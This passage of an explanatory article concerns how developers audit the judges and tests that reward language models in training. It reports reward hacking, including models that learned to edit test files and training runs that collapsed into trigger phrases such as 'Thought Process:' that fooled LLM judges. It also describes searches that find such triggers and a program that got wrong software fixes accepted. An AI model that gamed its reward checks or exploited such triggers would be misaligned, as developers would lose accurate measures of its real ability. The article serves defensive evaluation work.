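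The extra tests were imperfect too. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and confirmed only 48% as wrong programs. The others included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected. A developer who fully trusted the larger set of tests would have counted roughly twice as many errors as there really were.

These results come from short problems and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model might find a general way to pass weak tests, as the models that learned to edit test files did. The audit is good evidence of where a reward is wrong, but the damage depends on whether the model can learn a consistent behavior from those errors.

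### Why fixed test sets mislead

A fixed test measures a judge on answers that other models wrote earlier, and judges often do worse on answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both models, its J (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. These figures compare different models rather than stages of one training run, but a model that improves in training could cause a similar decline.

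An exploratory part of Zhang's study supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, read programs that had passed the leaky tests and rated how likely each was to be correct. For programs by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rated a correct program above an incorrect one 89% of the time. For its own programs, it did so 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

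A second large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged DeepSeek's programs about as badly as DeepSeek did. Strong models' mistakes therefore seem harder to spot whichever model is judging, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out that judges are worse at finding their own mistakes. Either way, an audit on a small model's answers can make a judge look ready to train a large model when it isn't.

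*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how judges' errors change between versions of an *agent*, a system that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The study compared three LLM judges' grades for software fixes from 35 coding agents with the results of software tests. The judges' error rates depended on which agent had written the fix, even for the same task and the same test result. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, the judges accepted a larger share of the fixes that failed the tests when they came from more capable versions.

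Such shifts matter when a developer uses old error rates to correct new scores. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from the old version of a model, so J is 0.5. It accepts 80% and 40% from the new version. Both versions are right half the time, but the judge accepts 55% of the old version's answers and 60% of the new one's, a false gain of 5 points. Correcting the new score with the old rates gives

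$$\frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.5} = 0.60,$$

which is a false gain of 10 points over the true 50%. Dividing by J removes the effect of errors that stayed the same but magnifies the effect of those that changed.

In Li's main experiment, reusing the old version's rates raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase comes from noise in the estimated rates, which the division also magnifies. The study is about evaluating finished agents, and errors may shift less within a single training run. But the same problem would affect anyone who measured a judge's error rates before training and used them to estimate how much the trained model had really improved.

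*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analyses another problem, which arises when developers correct a known bias. Suppose an audit finds that a reward model adds 0.2 points per 100 words, and the developer subtracts that amount from every score. A second audit on the same answers will find no length bias, because the correction was calculated from those answers. But the trained model will write different answers. If the reward model adds 0.5 points per 100 words on these, a bias of 0.3 points per 100 words remains, and the trained model can still exploit any other bias.

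The paper proves more generally that no score based only on a fixed set of audited answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or made the trained model worse, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The proof does not show that corrections usually fail.

One experiment shows a judge's bias passing to the model it trains. Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and accuracy on TriviaQA's open questions fell. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the loss. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

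Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected training from length to confident wording. The penalty may have caused this new fault more directly, by discouraging expressions of doubt because they take up tokens.

A published correction for length bias can pass its audit and then fail when the corrected reward model selects among new answers. Of 30 published works on removing such biases, none reported the evidence needed to rule this out. Changing a judge's rubric can likewise make the model it trains worse without lowering the judge's benchmark accuracy.

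### Checks on the model's own answers

In a better audit, the model that the developer plans to train answers the training questions, and the judge grades the answers with the same instructions, reference answers and threshold that it will use in training. The best evidence for this approach comes from Zhang's study, where 16 programs per problem were enough to rank the problems by their later false positives. For 250 problems, this means generating 4,000 programs, without training the model.

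However, sixteen answers are too few to rule out frequent false positives on a single question. If only four of them pass the original tests and all four are right, the true share of passing answers that are wrong could still be as high as 60%. Estimating the judge's overall false-positive rate takes fewer answers per question but a larger total number of trusted labels. To measure a rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, a developer needs about 380 answers known to be wrong.

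The developer should record false positives and false negatives separately, because false positives reduced accuracy more than false negatives at the same J in Rad and colleagues' experiments. It also helps to sort the errors by type of question and answer, as Yue and Vance did when they counted rejections before training.

False negatives take fewer resources to find than false positives. Xin's rewrites need no labels and run on ordinary processors. For errors that these rewrites don't cover, Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a small language model rechecks about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections.

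Catching false positives requires a stricter reference, such as more software tests, but the repairs can focus on a few problems. In Zhang's main experiment, the tests for 18 of the 250 problems accounted for about half of all false positives. The repairs also need checking, because they can introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 62% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

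### Searching for triggers

Random samples are a poor way to find exploitable errors. In the earlier theoretical example, the judge always passed answers containing a certain phrase. In a sample of 300 wrong answers, only about three of the roughly 92 false positives would contain that phrase. The developer has to search for such triggers directly.

Gupta and Joshi describe several such searches. In one, researchers gave LLM judges answers that contained only an opening phrase or a symbol such as a colon. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of these answers and GPT-4o accepted 15%. In training with a susceptible judge, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

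Another study used a judge's own most probable outputs to find triggers. Five of ten training runs against that kind of judge on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to reject the triggers. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. This is good evidence that a search can find errors that matter in training, although the study covers only one pairing of model and judge.

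An audit that finds no flaws is less informative than one that does. After judges were repaired, new searches found further triggers that they accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A reward model that scores each step of a solution had resisted one kind of automated attack, but a model still learned to exploit it in training. An audit can also find flaws that the trained model doesn't exploit. For example, Huang and colleagues' original verifier accepted many deliberately bad answers that the trained model never discovered.

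For software tests, a program can do the search by trying to get a wrong solution accepted. One such program succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 18.4% when it had a single attempt. An automated procedure then repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total. Searching and repairing can therefore cost very little compared with a training run, at least for tasks that a program can check.

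A developer can also imitate the pressure of training by having the judge pick the best of many answers to each question. If a feature appears in 1% of answers, at least one answer in a set of 64 will have it 47% of the time, and a judge that favours the feature will tend to pick such an answer. The developer then uses a trusted reference to check whether the picks are better. Zhang cites a result by Zhou in which this kind of selection alone reproduced the inflated scores that had appeared after training with an LLM judge.

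Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any bias correction through selection or a training run, with at least two different models. They also advise measuring length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. Most of the work is writing and grading many answers per question. Selection tests only answers that the untrained model can already write, so it will miss habits that build up over hundreds of updates.

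### Repeating the audit during training

The audit has to continue after training starts because the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a run whose judge, the model's majority vote, would have passed an audit at the start. The share of correct rewards then fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

Some of this monitoring takes almost no extra work, because training has already produced the answers. Zhang ran the extra tests on programs written during training and found 74 leaky problems that the first audit had classed as clean because its 16 samples were too few. Wang and colleagues' method of comparing early and late training logs can identify new habits without trusted labels.

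Where labels are needed, the developer should collect new ones at each stage for the same questions, so that differences in difficulty don't hide a change in the judge. Using the judge's own verdicts alongside the labels only slightly reduces the number of labels needed. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%, about as much as nine more labels would have.

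Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward, along with results from both the best and the final version of the model. Comparing the two rewards shows when they begin to diverge, and a saved earlier version lets the developer go back to that point. These checks can still miss a habit that nobody thought to measure, which the developer then has to trace after release, as OpenAI did with the goblins.
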